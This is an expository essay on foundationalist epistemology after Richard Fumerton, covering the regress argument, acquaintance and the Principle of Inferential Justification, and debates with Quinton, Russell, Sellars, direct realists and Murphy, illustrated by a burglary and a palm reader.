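# The Justification of Inference in Foundationalist Epistemology, after Richard Fumerton

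## Foundational beliefs, inferred beliefs and the regress argument

Foundationalism is a theory in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. People base most of their beliefs on other beliefs. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from any other belief, and that all other justified beliefs rest on these. The view is very old. Aristotle argued in the *Posterior Analytics* that not all knowledge comes by proof from other knowledge. Descartes wanted to build on truths he could not doubt, and Locke, Leibniz, Hume and Reid all seem to have been foundationalists of some sort, though they disagreed about much else. Most of the famous attacks on the view date from the twentieth century.

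According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalism*, a foundationalist must explain both what justifies the foundational beliefs and how those beliefs support the rest. Richard Fumerton, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, has a detailed account of the foundations, but he has argued since 1976 that the hard question is how they support other beliefs. Answering it requires explaining what makes one thing evidence for another, and what a person must grasp about the link between them before the evidence justifies her in drawing the conclusion.

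### Justified belief

A justified belief is a belief that the person has good reason to hold, where a good reason is one that bears on the belief's truth. People can have reasons of other kinds. Fumerton, in *Foundationalism*, a short book of 2022, describes a patient with an illness that will almost certainly kill her. She learns that her odds will go up very slightly if she can get herself to believe that she will recover. That gives her a prudential reason to believe it, much like a reason to take a pill, and it leaves her without evidence that she will in fact recover. (The case is a little awkward, because here believing does raise the chance that the belief is true. Fumerton's definition therefore excludes reasons that work by changing the world to fit the belief.)

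A justified belief can be false. If a man at a party introduces himself as Harry, the other guests have good reason to believe him, even if he is a habitual liar and is lying about his name. In that case they do not know that his name is Harry, since almost everyone agrees that a person can know only what is true.

Having a justification for a belief also differs from basing the belief on it. A juror might hear overwhelming evidence that the defendant is guilty, yet believe in his guilt only because he dislikes the man's face. Epistemologists call the justification this juror has *propositional*, and they call a belief's justification *doxastic* when the person holds the belief on the basis of the reasons she has. Fumerton concentrates on propositional justification, partly because he thinks that a belief is based on a justification when the justification causes it in the right sort of way.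 He has argued that philosophers have no special competence to find out what causes people's beliefs, though they can still ask what a person's evidence supports.

### Inferred and foundational beliefs

*Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Ali Hasan and Fumerton's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a woman who believes that the council will collect her rubbish tomorrow. She is justified in believing this only because she is justified in believing that tomorrow is Tuesday and that the council collects rubbish on Tuesdays. If she had merely guessed the day, her expectation would be no better justified than the guess. Beliefs usually depend on one another in this way. Her justification is *inferential*, which means that her belief is justified because she infers it, or could infer it, from other justified beliefs.

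The same question arises about the beliefs she cites. She thinks that tomorrow is Tuesday because this morning's newspaper carried Monday's date, and she trusts the date because the newspaper has been right before. Each answer brings in another belief, which needs its own justification.

Now suppose that she stubs her toe on the bin while putting it out. Fumerton remarks that asking what her evidence is that she is in pain "invites an incredulous stare". She does not seem to infer it from anything. Her justification is *noninferential*, or foundational, meaning it does not depend on her having other justified beliefs. Philosophers have suggested that we also have noninferential justification for believing simple truths that we grasp when we think of them, such as Leibniz's example that a circle is not a triangle.

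Hasan and Fumerton count a belief as foundational if it does not depend on the *justification* of another belief, even if it depends on the other belief's existence. For example, if a woman believes that it is raining and notices that she believes this, her belief about her own mind depends on her belief about the rain, since without it she would have nothing to notice. Her belief about her own mind is still foundational because it does not depend on whether she has any good reason to think that it is raining.

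### The regress argument

The best-known argument for foundationalism uses a single rule about inference, which is that a person gains justification for believing a conclusion P by inferring it from evidence E only if she is justified in believing E. Philosophers sometimes put it as "garbage in, garbage out". Hasan, in *The Structure of Justification*, imagines someone who believes that aliens have abducted every human being over six feet tall, notes that he is over six feet tall, and concludes that aliens have abducted him. The inference is valid, but if he has no reason to believe the claim about tall people, it gives him no reason to believe the conclusion. If unjustified premises could justify conclusions, anyone could justify any belief by finding a premise that entails it.

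With this rule the argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that all justification is inferential.
2. Then a person is justified in believing P only if she infers it from something else, E1, which by the rule she must be justified in believing.
3. She is justified in believing E1 only if she infers it from some E2 that she is justified in believing, and E2 only if she infers it from some E3, and so on without end.
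4. So to be justified in believing anything she would have to complete infinitely many inferences, which no finite being can do.
5. Therefore, if all justification is inferential, nobody is justified in believing anything.
6. But some beliefs are justified.
7. Therefore some justification is noninferential, and every inferentially justified belief traces back to beliefs that have it.

Someone might object to the third step that the chain could return to its starting point, so that the woman supports P with E1, E1 with E2, and E2 with P again. Hasan and Fumerton answer that if she is already justified in believing P, she does not need the circle, and if she is not, she cannot use P as a premise under the rule. Their answer interprets the rule as requiring that a premise be justified *before* it can support anything. This is a natural interpretation, but some opponents of foundationalism deny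 that justification must come in this order.

The first five steps show only that if anything is justified, then something is justified without inference. The argument needs its sixth step to show that anything is justified, and a sceptic who thinks that nobody has any justification for believing anything will refuse to grant it. The standard retort is that such a sceptic undermines herself, because if she is right she has no justification for her scepticism. Fumerton doubts that this would trouble her much, since she can put the argument forward and leave others to find the mistake. He adds that almost all philosophers, if forced to choose, would choose foundationalism over her position. That is no doubt true, but it only describes what they find harder to give up.

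If the woman who stubbed her toe plainly has a justification for believing that she is in pain, and plainly has not inferred that belief, then foundational justification exists, and the regress argument is not needed to show this. James Pryor, an American epistemologist, thinks that examples of this kind make the best argument for foundations. But they do not establish that everything else rests on foundations, and the regress argument is useful for that claim. Neither the examples nor the regress argument shows which beliefs are foundational beyond the obvious cases, or which inferences from them are good.

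### Coherentism and infinitism

*Coherentists* deny that justification passes in a line from premise to conclusion. They hold that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the rest of what the person believes, and that no belief has to be justified first. The usual objection is that a set of beliefs could fit together well and have nothing to do with how the world is. Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism at length in 1985, also found that to appeal to the coherence of his beliefs, he had to be justified in thinking that he held them, and coherence could not supply that justification. He later abandoned the theory and became a foundationalist.

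*Infinitists*, of whom Peter Klein is the best known, accept the endless chain and deny that it does any harm. A person cannot make infinitely many inferences, but she may not need to. In some sense she already has infinitely many justified beliefs (that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 1, and so on), and it may be enough that a further reason is always available when she looks for one. This is a fair reply to the fourth step of the regress argument, at least for anyone who allows that a belief can be inferentially justified when the person *could* infer it but has not. A more serious problem, as Hasan argues, is that adding beliefs to a chain does not make any of them more likely to be true. If it is arbitrary to stop at one unsupported belief, it is hard to see how an infinite series of beliefs is any less arbitrary when nothing outside the series connects it to the truth.

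Fumerton suspects that a related argument, about the concept of justification, is stronger than the one about finite minds. It compares justification with goodness. Taking blood-pressure tablets is good because it leads to something else that is good. Not everything could be good in that way, because we explain this kind of goodness by pointing to some other good thing, and eventually we need the idea of something good in itself. Similarly, explaining inferential justification as inference from something *justifiably* believed uses the idea of justification without explaining it. He therefore argues that we need the idea of a belief justified without inference before we can understand inferential justification. Klein replies that the comparison fails because the premises do not pass their justification on to the conclusion, and justification instead emerges from the infinite series as a whole.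 Even if Klein is right, Hasan's worry about truth remains.

### Fumerton's account of a foundational belief

Fumerton uses the notion of *acquaintance*, which he takes from Bertrand Russell, to explain how the woman can be justified in thinking that she is in pain when no other belief justifies her. Acquaintance is direct awareness of something, and it differs from belief in two ways. First, it is not a judgment, so being acquainted with a pain does not involve thinking anything about it. Second, it is a real relation, like kicking, and requires its object to exist. A person cannot be acquainted with a pain that does not exist, just as she cannot kick a ball that isn't there, but she can have beliefs about things that do not exist.

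Fumerton thinks acquaintance is too basic to define, so he uses an example to point it out, which he and Hasan repeat in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description*. A man has a pain, becomes absorbed in a conversation, and doesn't notice the pain for some minutes. When the conversation ends, he notices it again. Perhaps the pain stopped and restarted. But if it makes sense to suppose that the pain continued throughout, then acquaintance is the relation the man had to his pain before the conversation, lost during it, and regained afterwards. Some philosophers, including BonJour, deny that a pain can continue without any awareness of it, and would say the man failed to attend to it.

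Awareness of a fact is not enough to justify a belief about it. Suppose someone is aware of a ten-sided figure in her visual field and believes that there is a decagon there, but she is bad at telling decagons from other many-sided shapes and the belief is a lucky guess. Although her belief is true, it is not justified, because she does not see that it fits the fact she is aware of.

Fumerton accordingly requires three acts of acquaintance. A person has noninferential justification for believing P when she has the thought that P and is acquainted with

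- the thought that P,
- the fact that P, and
- the correspondence between the thought and the fact.

When a woman stubs her toe, she is directly aware of her pain, of her thought that she is in pain, and of the correspondence between the two. On Fumerton's view, a thought is true when it corresponds to a fact, so she is directly aware of everything that makes her thought true and does not need to infer that she is in pain. Her neighbour, who hears her shout and believes that she is in pain, has to infer it from her behaviour.

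The account is meant to stop the regress, and it can do so because acquaintance is not a belief. Critics usually respond with a dilemma that goes back to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. If the awareness that supports a foundational belief involves a judgment, then that judgment needs justifying. If it does not, it is unclear how the awareness can give anyone a reason to believe something. Fumerton accepts that no single act of acquaintance justifies anything, but holds that the three together do, since the person is aware of a thought, which can be true or false, and also of its fit with the facts.

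Many philosophers reply that they have never noticed being acquainted with a correspondence. Hasan (2013), in *Internalist Foundationalism and the Sellarsian Dilemma*, answers that we should expect this. To verify that she is acquainted with a correspondence, a person would have to be acquainted with that acquaintance, with her thought about it, and with the correspondence between the two, which is much more complicated than having the original awareness. This answer weakens the objection but gives the doubter no reason to think she has such an awareness.

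Another difficulty is explaining how mistaken beliefs can be justified. No one can be acquainted with a fact that does not exist, so the three conditions seem to allow only true foundational beliefs. Yet a person could surely mistake an itch for a mild pain and have some justification for the belief. Fumerton has at times allowed that acquaintance with a fact very similar to the fact that P, and with a very close correspondence, gives a weaker and fallible justification. Tucker, in *Acquaintance and Fallible Non-Inferential Justification*, objects that awareness that a sensation is a painless itch can hardly be part of a reason to think it is a pain. The objection looks right for anyone fully aware of that fact, but philosophers still dispute whether an acquaintance theorist can describe the case in some other way.

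### Internalism and externalism

Fumerton's account is a form of *internalism*, the view that a person is justified in believing something only if she is aware of, or has access to, something that bears on its truth. (Some philosophers instead use the word for the view that a person's justification depends only on her states of mind.) *Externalism* is the view that a belief can be justified by facts of which the believer is unaware, such as the reliability of its source. Alvin Goldman's *What is justified belief*, published in 1979, is the classic statement. Goldman holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if the processes that produced it usually produce true beliefs. He does not assume that the believer knows her belief is justified or could state a justification for it.

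Goldman's externalist theory has a foundationalist structure. Some belief-forming processes start from something other than beliefs, such as stimulation of the eyes. If such a process is reliable, the beliefs it produces are justified without support from other beliefs. Other processes, including inference, take beliefs as input. The beliefs they produce are justified if the input beliefs are justified and the process usually leads from truths to truths. Goldman thus keeps the rule on which the regress argument depends, but he differs from Fumerton about what stops the regress.

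Foundationalists also differ about what happens after the regress stops. On most versions of the acquaintance theory, the only foundations are a person's present sensations and thoughts and some simple necessary truths, so beliefs about next Tuesday, the council, the newspaper or the bin are not foundational. Fumerton points out in *The Epistemic Role of Testimony* that, whatever foundational beliefs are, a foundationalist also needs an account of how people get from them to the rest of what they justifiably believe. An externalist can say that the woman with the rubbish needs justified premises and a reliable way of reasoning from them, even if she has no idea that it is reliable. Fumerton thinks that she must also be justified in believing that her premises make her conclusion probable, a condition he builds into his Principle of Inferential Justification. The next question is what justifies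 her in inferring anything further from the foundations.

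## A burgled house: what we infer and what justifies us

A woman comes home and finds a window broken, footprints on the carpet and her valuables missing. She concludes at once that a thief broke in. Fumerton uses an example like this in his 1976 paper *Inferential Justification and Empiricism*, where he argues that foundationalists should treat inference as their central problem.

If someone asked the woman why she thinks a thief had been there, she would mention the window, the footprints and the missing valuables. These facts support her conclusion only together with much else that she knows, such as that windows rarely break by themselves, that people leave footprints, that her family has keys, and that some people steal. If she lived in a town where bailiffs routinely climbed in through windows to seize debtors' goods, the same facts might give her better reason to suspect bailiffs than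 a thief. She does not go through this background knowledge when she sees the window, but if she had no justification for any of it, she would have no justification for her conclusion.

So a belief can be inferentially justified even if the person did not consciously reason her way to it. Opponents of foundationalism accept this too. In *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, BonJour (1978), then a coherentist, says that a person need never have rehearsed the justifying argument, to others or to herself, as long as the inference is available to her and is ultimately her reason for the belief. His example is his belief that the piece of paper in front of him is the one he was typing on the day before. Hardly anyone would think of that belief as a conclusion, and it takes some effort to state the argument for it.

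### Do people infer physical objects from their experiences?

Fumerton needs this point to defend a traditional form of empiricism, which holds that a person can know only her own experiences without inference. She has to infer everything else about the world, including that there is a window in front of her. Quinton (1955), in *The Problem of Perception*, objected that experiences simply cause people to believe in physical objects, without any inference. Someone who looks at a window does not note patches of colour and then conclude that a window is their likeliest cause. Most of the time she pays no attention to her experiences at all.

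This objection combines several claims, and Fumerton answers them separately. One is that the woman does no conscious reasoning when she looks at the window. That is true, but she also does none when she thinks of the thief, and her belief about the thief plainly depends on other beliefs.

Another objection is that she has no beliefs about her experiences to reason from. Fumerton answers by distinguishing *occurrent* beliefs, which a person is consciously thinking, from *dispositional* beliefs, which she holds without thinking of them. The woman has believed for years, even while asleep, that windows rarely break by themselves. The burglary example shows that dispositional beliefs can support a conclusion without coming to mind. She may also have dispositional beliefs about how things look to her, and these may support her beliefs about windows.

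Inferences vary widely in how explicit they are. An insurance assessor may write out the evidence for a burglary line by line. The owner leaps to her conclusion but can cite the window if anyone asks. An experienced police officer may feel sure that the owner staged the burglary, and only later realise that the reason was the broken glass lying outside. In all these cases the person has noticed the evidence, even if she cannot yet put it into words. It is harder to say what the owner has noticed when she simply sees that the window is broken. She could probably say how it looked if someone asked. But being ready to *form* a belief when asked is different from already holding one, and a small child who sees a broken window may not have the idea of a "look" at all. The dispositional answer is therefore convincing about the background to the burglary, but much less so about experience.

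Quinton's remaining claim, that experience causes beliefs about objects directly, needs a different reply. It depends on what inferential justification requires.

### What dispositional beliefs do to the regress argument

Fumerton admits that the best-known argument for his own theory is weaker if dispositional beliefs can justify. The regress argument relies on the claim that no finite being can complete infinitely many inferences, which is clearly true if a person has to go through them one at a time. But the woman did not go through her inference, and the beliefs behind it supported it while she was thinking about her jewellery. If infinitely many dispositional beliefs could support one another in the same way, she would have no task to complete, and her finite mind would not matter. BonJour makes a similar point when he warns against thinking of the regress as a series of events in time.

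BonJour nevertheless doubted that an ordinary person has an infinite number of beliefs. The infinitists' examples from arithmetic suggest that she might, if belief can be dispositional. But these beliefs would not help justify her belief about the burglary. An infinitist needs an endless series in which each belief is a reason for the one before it, and beliefs about large numbers are not reasons to believe that her house was burgled. Such a series is much harder to find behind an ordinary belief. This is a good reason to doubt that people have infinite chains of justification, but the regress argument no longer shows, as it was supposed to, that they *could not* have them. Fumerton's comparison of justification with goodness is unaffected, because it does not rely on the limits of finite minds.

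### Two definitions, and a weaker one

Fumerton's definitions of inferential justification differ in how much a person has to grasp. According to the more demanding of the two that fit the burglary, which he labels D1, a person has an inferentially justified belief in P on the basis of E if

- she believes P,
- she is justified in believing E, and also in believing that E makes P probable,
- she believes P because she believes both of those things, and
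- she is not justified in believing anything else that, when added to E, would stop the evidence making P probable.

Under D2, E must make P probable and her justified belief in E must cause her to believe P, but she need not believe anything about the connection between E and P. The condition about further evidence stays the same.

To apply either definition to the burglary, we have to decide what E is. If E is only the window, the footprints and the missing valuables, it is doubtful that E makes a burglary probable, as the town with the bailiffs illustrates. So suppose that E also includes the background. The woman is justified in believing all of E, but D1 also requires that she be justified in believing that E makes a burglary probable. She has probably never consciously thought this, but she may well believe it dispositionally, since she would be astonished to hear that broken windows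 and missing jewellery have no bearing on whether a thief has been in the house. It is harder to be sure that she meets D1's other requirement, that she believes a thief broke in partly *because* she has this belief about her evidence.

Now suppose that her young son comes in behind her and sees the same things. He has learned from stories how burglars behave, and what he knows causes him to conclude, as she did, that one has been there. But he has never had a thought about evidence or probability, and perhaps he is too young to have one. D2 counts his belief as justified and D1 does not. Many people will want to side with D2 about the boy. Others will say that his mother has something he lacks, because she could still tell good evidence from bad if the facts were a little different.

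On either definition, the woman would lose her justification if she found a note from her sister saying that she had locked herself out, climbed in through the window and taken the valuables to the bank. The window and the footprints would still be evidence, but together with the note they would no longer make a burglary probable.

Fumerton has kept both ideas in some form. D1's requirement about the connection between E and P became clause 2 of his Principle of Inferential Justification. His 2022 book distinguishes ideal justification from justification that falls short of the ideal, which allows that people like the boy may still be justified. Michael Huemer, who rejects the principle, defends a condition close to D2 in *Fumerton's Principle of Inferential Justification*, namely that E must in fact make P probable.

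If Quinton is right about perception, neither D1 nor D2 can handle it, because both require a justified belief in E, and the woman has no such belief if she has no belief about how the window looks. A foundationalist could respond by weakening the account again, so that the experience itself takes the place of the belief. The window looks broken to her, and its looking that way both causes her to believe that it is broken and makes it probable that it is. A belief could then be inferentially justified, in a thin sense, without the person having any premise in mind, even dispositionally.

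### Why a cause is not enough

The weakest account helps to explain Fumerton's main argument for putting inference first. Suppose Quinton is right that experience merely causes our beliefs about objects. Plenty of things cause beliefs without justifying them. A blow on the head or a hypnotist might cause the woman to believe that there is a thief in the house. If her experience of the window justifies her and the blow does not, we need to know what the difference is. Fumerton thinks that the experience has to make the belief probable. So even if the empiricists are wrong that we *infer* the window from the experience, we still have to ask, as they did, whether the experience is good evidence for the window.

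This is a strong argument against the view that Quinton's observation settles the matter. A description of how people form their beliefs cannot by itself show that the beliefs are justified. In *Epistemic Probability*, Fumerton (2004) concludes more generally that the relation of making probable, which holds between propositions, is among the most important conceptual building blocks in epistemology.

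The argument doesn't settle whether a person must be aware that her experience makes her belief probable for the belief to be justified, or what the difference between the experience and the blow consists in. Goldman could explain the difference by saying that vision usually produces true beliefs and blows on the head do not, without using Fumerton's relation between propositions. This would be a rival account of the connection between evidence and belief, so the connection would remain just as central.

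Calling the problem one of *inference* is also somewhat awkward. An inference is ordinarily something a person does, and in the thin case she only looks. Fumerton's thesis is easier to defend if it concerns which claims make which others probable. It then applies equally to detectives, children and people looking at windows.

### Russell on the principles of inference

Bertrand Russell had argued for something similar near the end of his career. In *Human Knowledge, its scope and limits*, Russell (1948) writes that he believes in Semipalatinsk, a city in what is now Kazakhstan, because of things that have happened to him, such as what he has read and heard. These could all have happened even if the city did not exist. To infer from them that it does, he needs what he calls substantial principles of inference.

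Russell uses this to criticise people who are sceptical about only some things. A philosopher might deny that there are physical events nobody experiences but still believe in her own future, or in a past she has forgotten. But she also needs principles of inference to justify believing in her own future, and Russell says these principles lead to the beliefs she rejects. To hold a scepticism she can defend, she must reject every inference from what she has experienced. Russell thinks this position is logically faultless but psychologically impossible, and he suspects anyone who claims to hold it of being insincere.

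Russell had long held that inferences from observation need a principle that observation cannot supply. Pincock (2020), in *Russell and Logical Empiricism*, traces how his view of that principle changed. In 1914 Russell thought it was a truth of logic that, roughly, if something is true in all of very many known instances, it is very probably true in the next. He later accepted a narrower idea of logic, on which such a principle could not be logical, because a world that violated it would involve no contradiction. In about 1944, he decided that the principle was false.

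We can illustrate Pincock's argument with the burglary. Suppose that every house the woman has heard of with a broken window, footprints and missing valuables turned out to have been burgled, and she infers that hers has been burgled too. All those houses also belong to the class of burgled houses *other than hers*, so by the same rule she should infer that her own house belongs to that class, which is impossible. We can construct a class like this for any successful prediction. He concludes that anyone who applied the rule to every class would go wrong at least half the time. Nobody reasons this way, but the rule about instances allows it, so something else must determine which instances support which conclusions.

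Russell therefore replaced his single principle with five postulates about what the world is like. One is that, given any event, a very similar event very often occurs at a neighbouring time and place, so he can treat a lasting object as a series of similar events. Another is, roughly, that when similar complex events are grouped around a centre, they usually come from an event of the same structure at that centre, so listeners in many houses can infer a single broadcast from what their radios play. Experience does not establish these postulates. Russell says that scientific inference needs "principles which experience cannot render even probable", and admits that this is awkward for empiricism.

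Huemer has recently defended a similar conclusion in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*. He argues that all empirical reasoning requires background attitudes that observation, logic and conceptual analysis cannot justify, so empiricism is untenable for anyone who wants to avoid scepticism.

If Russell is right, a complete list of foundational beliefs about experience would still not justify the woman in believing anything about thieves, or even about windows. This supports Fumerton's view that inference is a problem in its own right. But Russell may not have been asking Fumerton's question. A. C. Grayling argues in *Russell, Experience, and the Roots of Science* that Russell wanted to explain how people get from experience to science, not to justify the step. Russell does assume at the start of his book that scientific knowledge is broadly acceptable. But he also says that the principles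 are needed for the *validity* of scientific inference, which goes beyond explaining how people arrive at it.

Russell says that we know the postulates in one sense but not in another, and that in the second sense we know nothing at all. He traces them to animals' habits of expectation, such as expecting something with a certain smell to be good to eat. Pincock interprets him as an early externalist, for whom a belief in a postulate can be justified simply because the world is as the postulate describes, with later successes adding to our confidence. This interpretation is controversial. Russell says earlier in the book that a person's reasons must come from her data alone, and Pincock has to rely on Russell's advice in the preface to prefer the later passage when two conflict. If the interpretation is correct, Russell agrees with Fumerton that inference needs a further principle, but disagrees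 with D1 about whether the person drawing the inference has to be justified in believing it.

### The case for starting with the foundations

Many epistemologists think Fumerton has the order wrong. BonJour argued in 1978 that foundationalism survives mainly because the regress argument seems to eliminate every alternative, and that an argument by elimination cannot be conclusive until someone has examined the remaining alternative. For him the main problem is whether any belief can be justified in the way foundationalists say. He notes that foundationalists need foundational beliefs to be only adequately justified, not certain or infallible. Some foundationalists require even less, saying that foundational beliefs have a low degree of justification, which increases as they fit together. He thinks these theories face the same basic objection. And if the woman is not justified in believing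 anything without inference, there is no point in asking what she may infer from her foundations.

The objection behind this goes back to Sellars. He argues that when someone sees something green and reports "This is green", her report expresses knowledge only if she knows that, in standard conditions, such reports are signs of green things. Poston (2006), in *Sellars and Socrates*, reconstructs the argument as follows.

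1. A person knows something by observation, on a certain basis, only if she knows that this basis is a reliable indicator of it.
2. So she has observational knowledge only if she also knows some general truths about what indicates what.
3. So no piece of observational knowledge can stand independently of everything else she knows, as the foundations are supposed to.

The obvious reply is that she could only have learned the general truths by observation, which starts a new regress. Sellars answered that she does not need to know the general truths before she makes any observations. He said that calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where a person can justify what she says. Poston finds this somewhat mysterious, but it does at least explain why Sellars thought it wrong to credit someone with a single piece of observational knowledge and no general knowledge.

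In his version, which drops the reference to reliable signs, BonJour argues that if a belief is justified, there must be a reason why it is likely to be true, and the person must herself possess this reason. He claims that she can possess it only by being justified in believing premises from which it follows that her belief is likely to be true. At least one of these premises must be empirical, so no empirical belief is foundational. Fumerton answers that a person can also possess a reason by being acquainted with the fact that makes her belief true. Externalists answer that she does not need to possess the reason.

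Sellars's argument begins from a premise very close to the most distinctive requirement of D1, that a person who believes something on some basis must know, or be justified in believing, that the basis supports it. Sellars applies this to observation, and Fumerton applies it only to inference. Sellars's argument about foundations therefore helps Fumerton's case that a person has to grasp the connection between her grounds and her belief, but Fumerton must explain why the requirement stops at inference. He can say that when a woman is acquainted with her pain, the very fact she believes in is before her mind, whereas the window could be broken without a thief. This explanation depends on his theory of acquaintance, so he cannot leave the question about foundations until later.

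### Direct realism

Other foundationalists count many more beliefs as foundational. *Epistemological direct realism* is the view that some beliefs about physical objects are noninferentially justified. On this view, the woman can be justified in believing that the window is broken without having any justified beliefs about how it looks. The classic defender is Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher. Berkeley and Hume had argued that there is no good inference from our sensations to material bodies. As Keith DeRose explains in *Direct warrant realism*, Reid agreed but denied that we need such an inference.

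Whether we need an inference therefore depends on what is in the foundations, and this is the best argument for settling their contents first. Poston's history also supports that order. Early foundationalists began with private experiences, found it hard to infer truths about the physical world from them, and responded by adding beliefs about the physical world to the foundations. But this history shows why someone might begin with inference, since the difficulty of the inference led early foundationalists to expand the foundations.

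Direct realism does not remove the problem of inference. Hardly anyone would say that the woman's belief about the thief is foundational, because she did not see a thief. Silins, in *Experience Does Justify Belief*, argues that experience can by itself justify beliefs about the external world, but he gives a similar example. Someone looks out at a snowy street in the morning and believes that a neighbour is probably shovelling. Her experience alone does not justify this belief, because she also needs a reason to think that snow makes shovelling likely. Direct realists have fewer inferences to explain than traditional empiricists, but they must still explain those about thieves, neighbours, the past and the future.

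Silins and Fumerton disagree about simpler beliefs, such as the belief that a tomato is red. Silins calls justification from an experience *basic* if it does not depend on the person having independent reason to hold other beliefs. He thinks looking at the tomato can provide basic justification, just as a sharp pain can justify someone in believing she is in pain. Fumerton thinks experience justifies beliefs about objects only together with support for background beliefs about what best explains the experience.

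In one of his arguments, Fumerton claims that a person who has the concept *red* has to assume, for example, that a thing can stay the same colour while looking different in different light. If she relies on this assumption when she calls a tomato red, she needs a reason to believe the assumption, so her experience alone does not justify her judgment.

Silins replies that a red car parked partly in shade still looks red all over, so her experience may already allow for the light without help from any belief. He also argues that even if a person must have a certain reason in order to have a concept, that reason need not be part of her justification whenever she uses the concept. Anyone who has the concept *red* presumably has reason to believe that red things are red, but this trivial belief does not help justify her in thinking that the tomato is red. The last point seems right, so Fumerton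 needs to show that the assumption about light plays a part in the justification, and is not just something that everyone with the concept believes.

Silins also suggests that some beliefs, such as the bare belief that *that* is *there*, may use concepts so thin that they involve no assumptions. He grants that such beliefs may be too thin to support everything else we believe, and the woman with the broken window does need to know more than that something is there. This limitation matters more to a foundationalist than to Silins, whose view does not commit him to foundationalism.

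Koons (2015) presents a related dilemma in *A Fatal Dilemma For Direct Realist Foundationalism*, which names Pryor, Huemer, William Alston and Alvin Plantinga among the view's recent advocates. The foundational beliefs might concern simple qualities such as colour and shape, or they might be more complex beliefs about objects. Koons argues that in both cases a person's observations are justified only if she already has other knowledge or justified beliefs. If this is correct, the direct realist's foundations are not foundations, and even seeing that a window is broken depends on other beliefs, as traditional empiricists thought, though not necessarily on beliefs about experience. A direct realist will want to know whether the other beliefs help to justify the observation or are merely beliefs that anyone capable of making it will have. Silins uses this distinction against Fumerton, and it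 is as important here.

Some direct realists can accept that experience makes beliefs about objects probable. Silins, who rejects reliabilism, says that even if experience provides basic justification, it may do so only under further conditions, such as a reliable connection to the world. Someone could therefore hold that the look of the window justifies the woman's belief that it is broken only because the look makes that belief probable, and that she needs no reason to think it does. On the weakest account of inferential justification, her belief would then count as inferentially justified, although the direct realist calls it foundational. This disagreement about the label matters less than the one about what she has to be aware of. Fumerton thinks that to have the best kind of justification for a belief that goes beyond what she is directly aware of, she must be justified in believing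 that her evidence makes that belief probable.

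## A line on the palm: must we be justified in trusting the connection?

Suppose someone predicts that Fred will die soon, citing as evidence that he has a serious and untreatable cancer. When a friend asks how she found out about the cancer, she admits that it is only a hunch. Since she has no good reason to think Fred has cancer, the friend will conclude that she has no justification for her prediction either. This case, which Hasan and Fumerton discuss in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, supports the "garbage in, garbage out" rule on which the regress argument relies.

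Now suppose she answers instead that Fred has a short "life line", the crease in the palm that palm readers take as a sign of how long a person will live. Nobody doubts her evidence this time, since anyone can look at Fred's hand. But her friend wants to know why she thinks creases in the palm have anything to do with length of life. If she has no reason to think so, he will reject her prediction again. So she seems to need justification for the connection between her evidence and her conclusion, as well as for the evidence itself.

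Fumerton combines the two requirements in his Principle of Inferential Justification, or PIJ. A person is justified in believing P on the basis of E only if

1. she is justified in believing E, and
2. she is justified in believing that E makes P probable.

Clause 1 is the rule from the regress argument, and most philosophers accept it. Clause 2 is D1's requirement about evidence, and it makes Fumerton an inferential internalist. Most of the criticism concerns clause 2.

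Perhaps the palm reader's prediction is unjustified only because there is no significant connection between life lines and length of life. To test this, Hasan and Fumerton suppose that people with short life lines do tend to die young, but that the palm reader has no reason to think so. Her prediction still seems unjustified. If it is, the lack of a connection cannot fully explain why the original prediction is unjustified.

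In Hasan and Fumerton's remaining example, someone predicts that Fred will die because he has just swallowed a lot of hemlock. She is justified in believing that he swallowed it, and she is right that hemlock kills people, but when the friend asks why she thinks hemlock is deadly, she says that it is just a hunch. Hasan and Fumerton think that she still has no justification for her prediction, so a true belief about the connection is not enough. They call clause 2 a natural but controversial account of what she lacks.

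### Can an unjustified premise justify a conclusion?

Clause 1 seems so obvious that philosophers rarely argue for it. Murphy (2015), in *Justified Belief from Unjustified Belief*, argues that it is false. His main example is a man who has at least twenty meetings a week. Going only by memory, the man believes that he is meeting Mary at noon next Wednesday. He knows that his memory for such details is poor. He is often a day off about midweek meetings, and he frequently gets the hour wrong too. So he is not justified in believing that the meeting is at noon on Wednesday. But he also knows that when he works out the week of a meeting from a memory like this, he is very often right. He infers that he is meeting Mary some time next week. Murphy thinks this belief is justified, although the man inferred it from an unjustified one.

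People often hold a belief that is too precise for their evidence and infer something vaguer from it. For example, a driver reads 78 miles per hour on a fifteen-year-old speedometer that nobody has recalibrated. She is not justified in believing that she is going exactly 78, but she infers that she is breaking the limit of 65, and that seems reasonable.

Murphy argues that otherwise opposed theories of justification can agree that the man's conclusion is justified. A reliabilist can say that the whole process, from the memory to the belief about the week, usually ends in a true belief. Those who think a justified belief is one formed responsibly can point out that the man knows his track record. Those who think a justified belief must fit the person's evidence can say that a meeting next week is part of the best explanation of what he remembers. Goldman's version of reliabilism is an exception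 because it requires inference to start from justified beliefs, but Murphy objects that Goldman gives no argument for this requirement.

Murphy suggests that the memory itself supports the man's conclusion. He calls the belief about Wednesday a "justification conduit", an unjustified belief that lets support pass from the memory to the vaguer conclusion. Only some unjustified beliefs can do this. If the man had inferred that the meeting was next Wednesday between 11:45 and 12:15, his conclusion would have been as doubtful as his premise. Murphy admits that he has no full theory of when a belief is a conduit.

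Someone might reply that the man's knowledge of his track record justifies him. Murphy agrees that this knowledge is part of the man's justification, but argues that it cannot be all of it, because without the belief about Wednesday he would never have come to think that he was meeting Mary next week.

That is true of how the man arrived at his conclusion. But Murphy's argument is about doxastic justification, and Fumerton is mainly interested in propositional justification, which depends only on the reasons a person has. The man has another argument available: he seems to remember a meeting with Mary at noon next Wednesday, and when he seems to remember something like that, the meeting nearly always falls in that week. He is justified in believing both premises, and neither implies that the meeting is on Wednesday. Murphy mentions similar reasoning only to distinguish it from what the man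 does, and does not evaluate it. If the man has this justification, clause 1 can still hold as a principle about the reasons people have, even if they sometimes reach their conclusions by worse reasoning.

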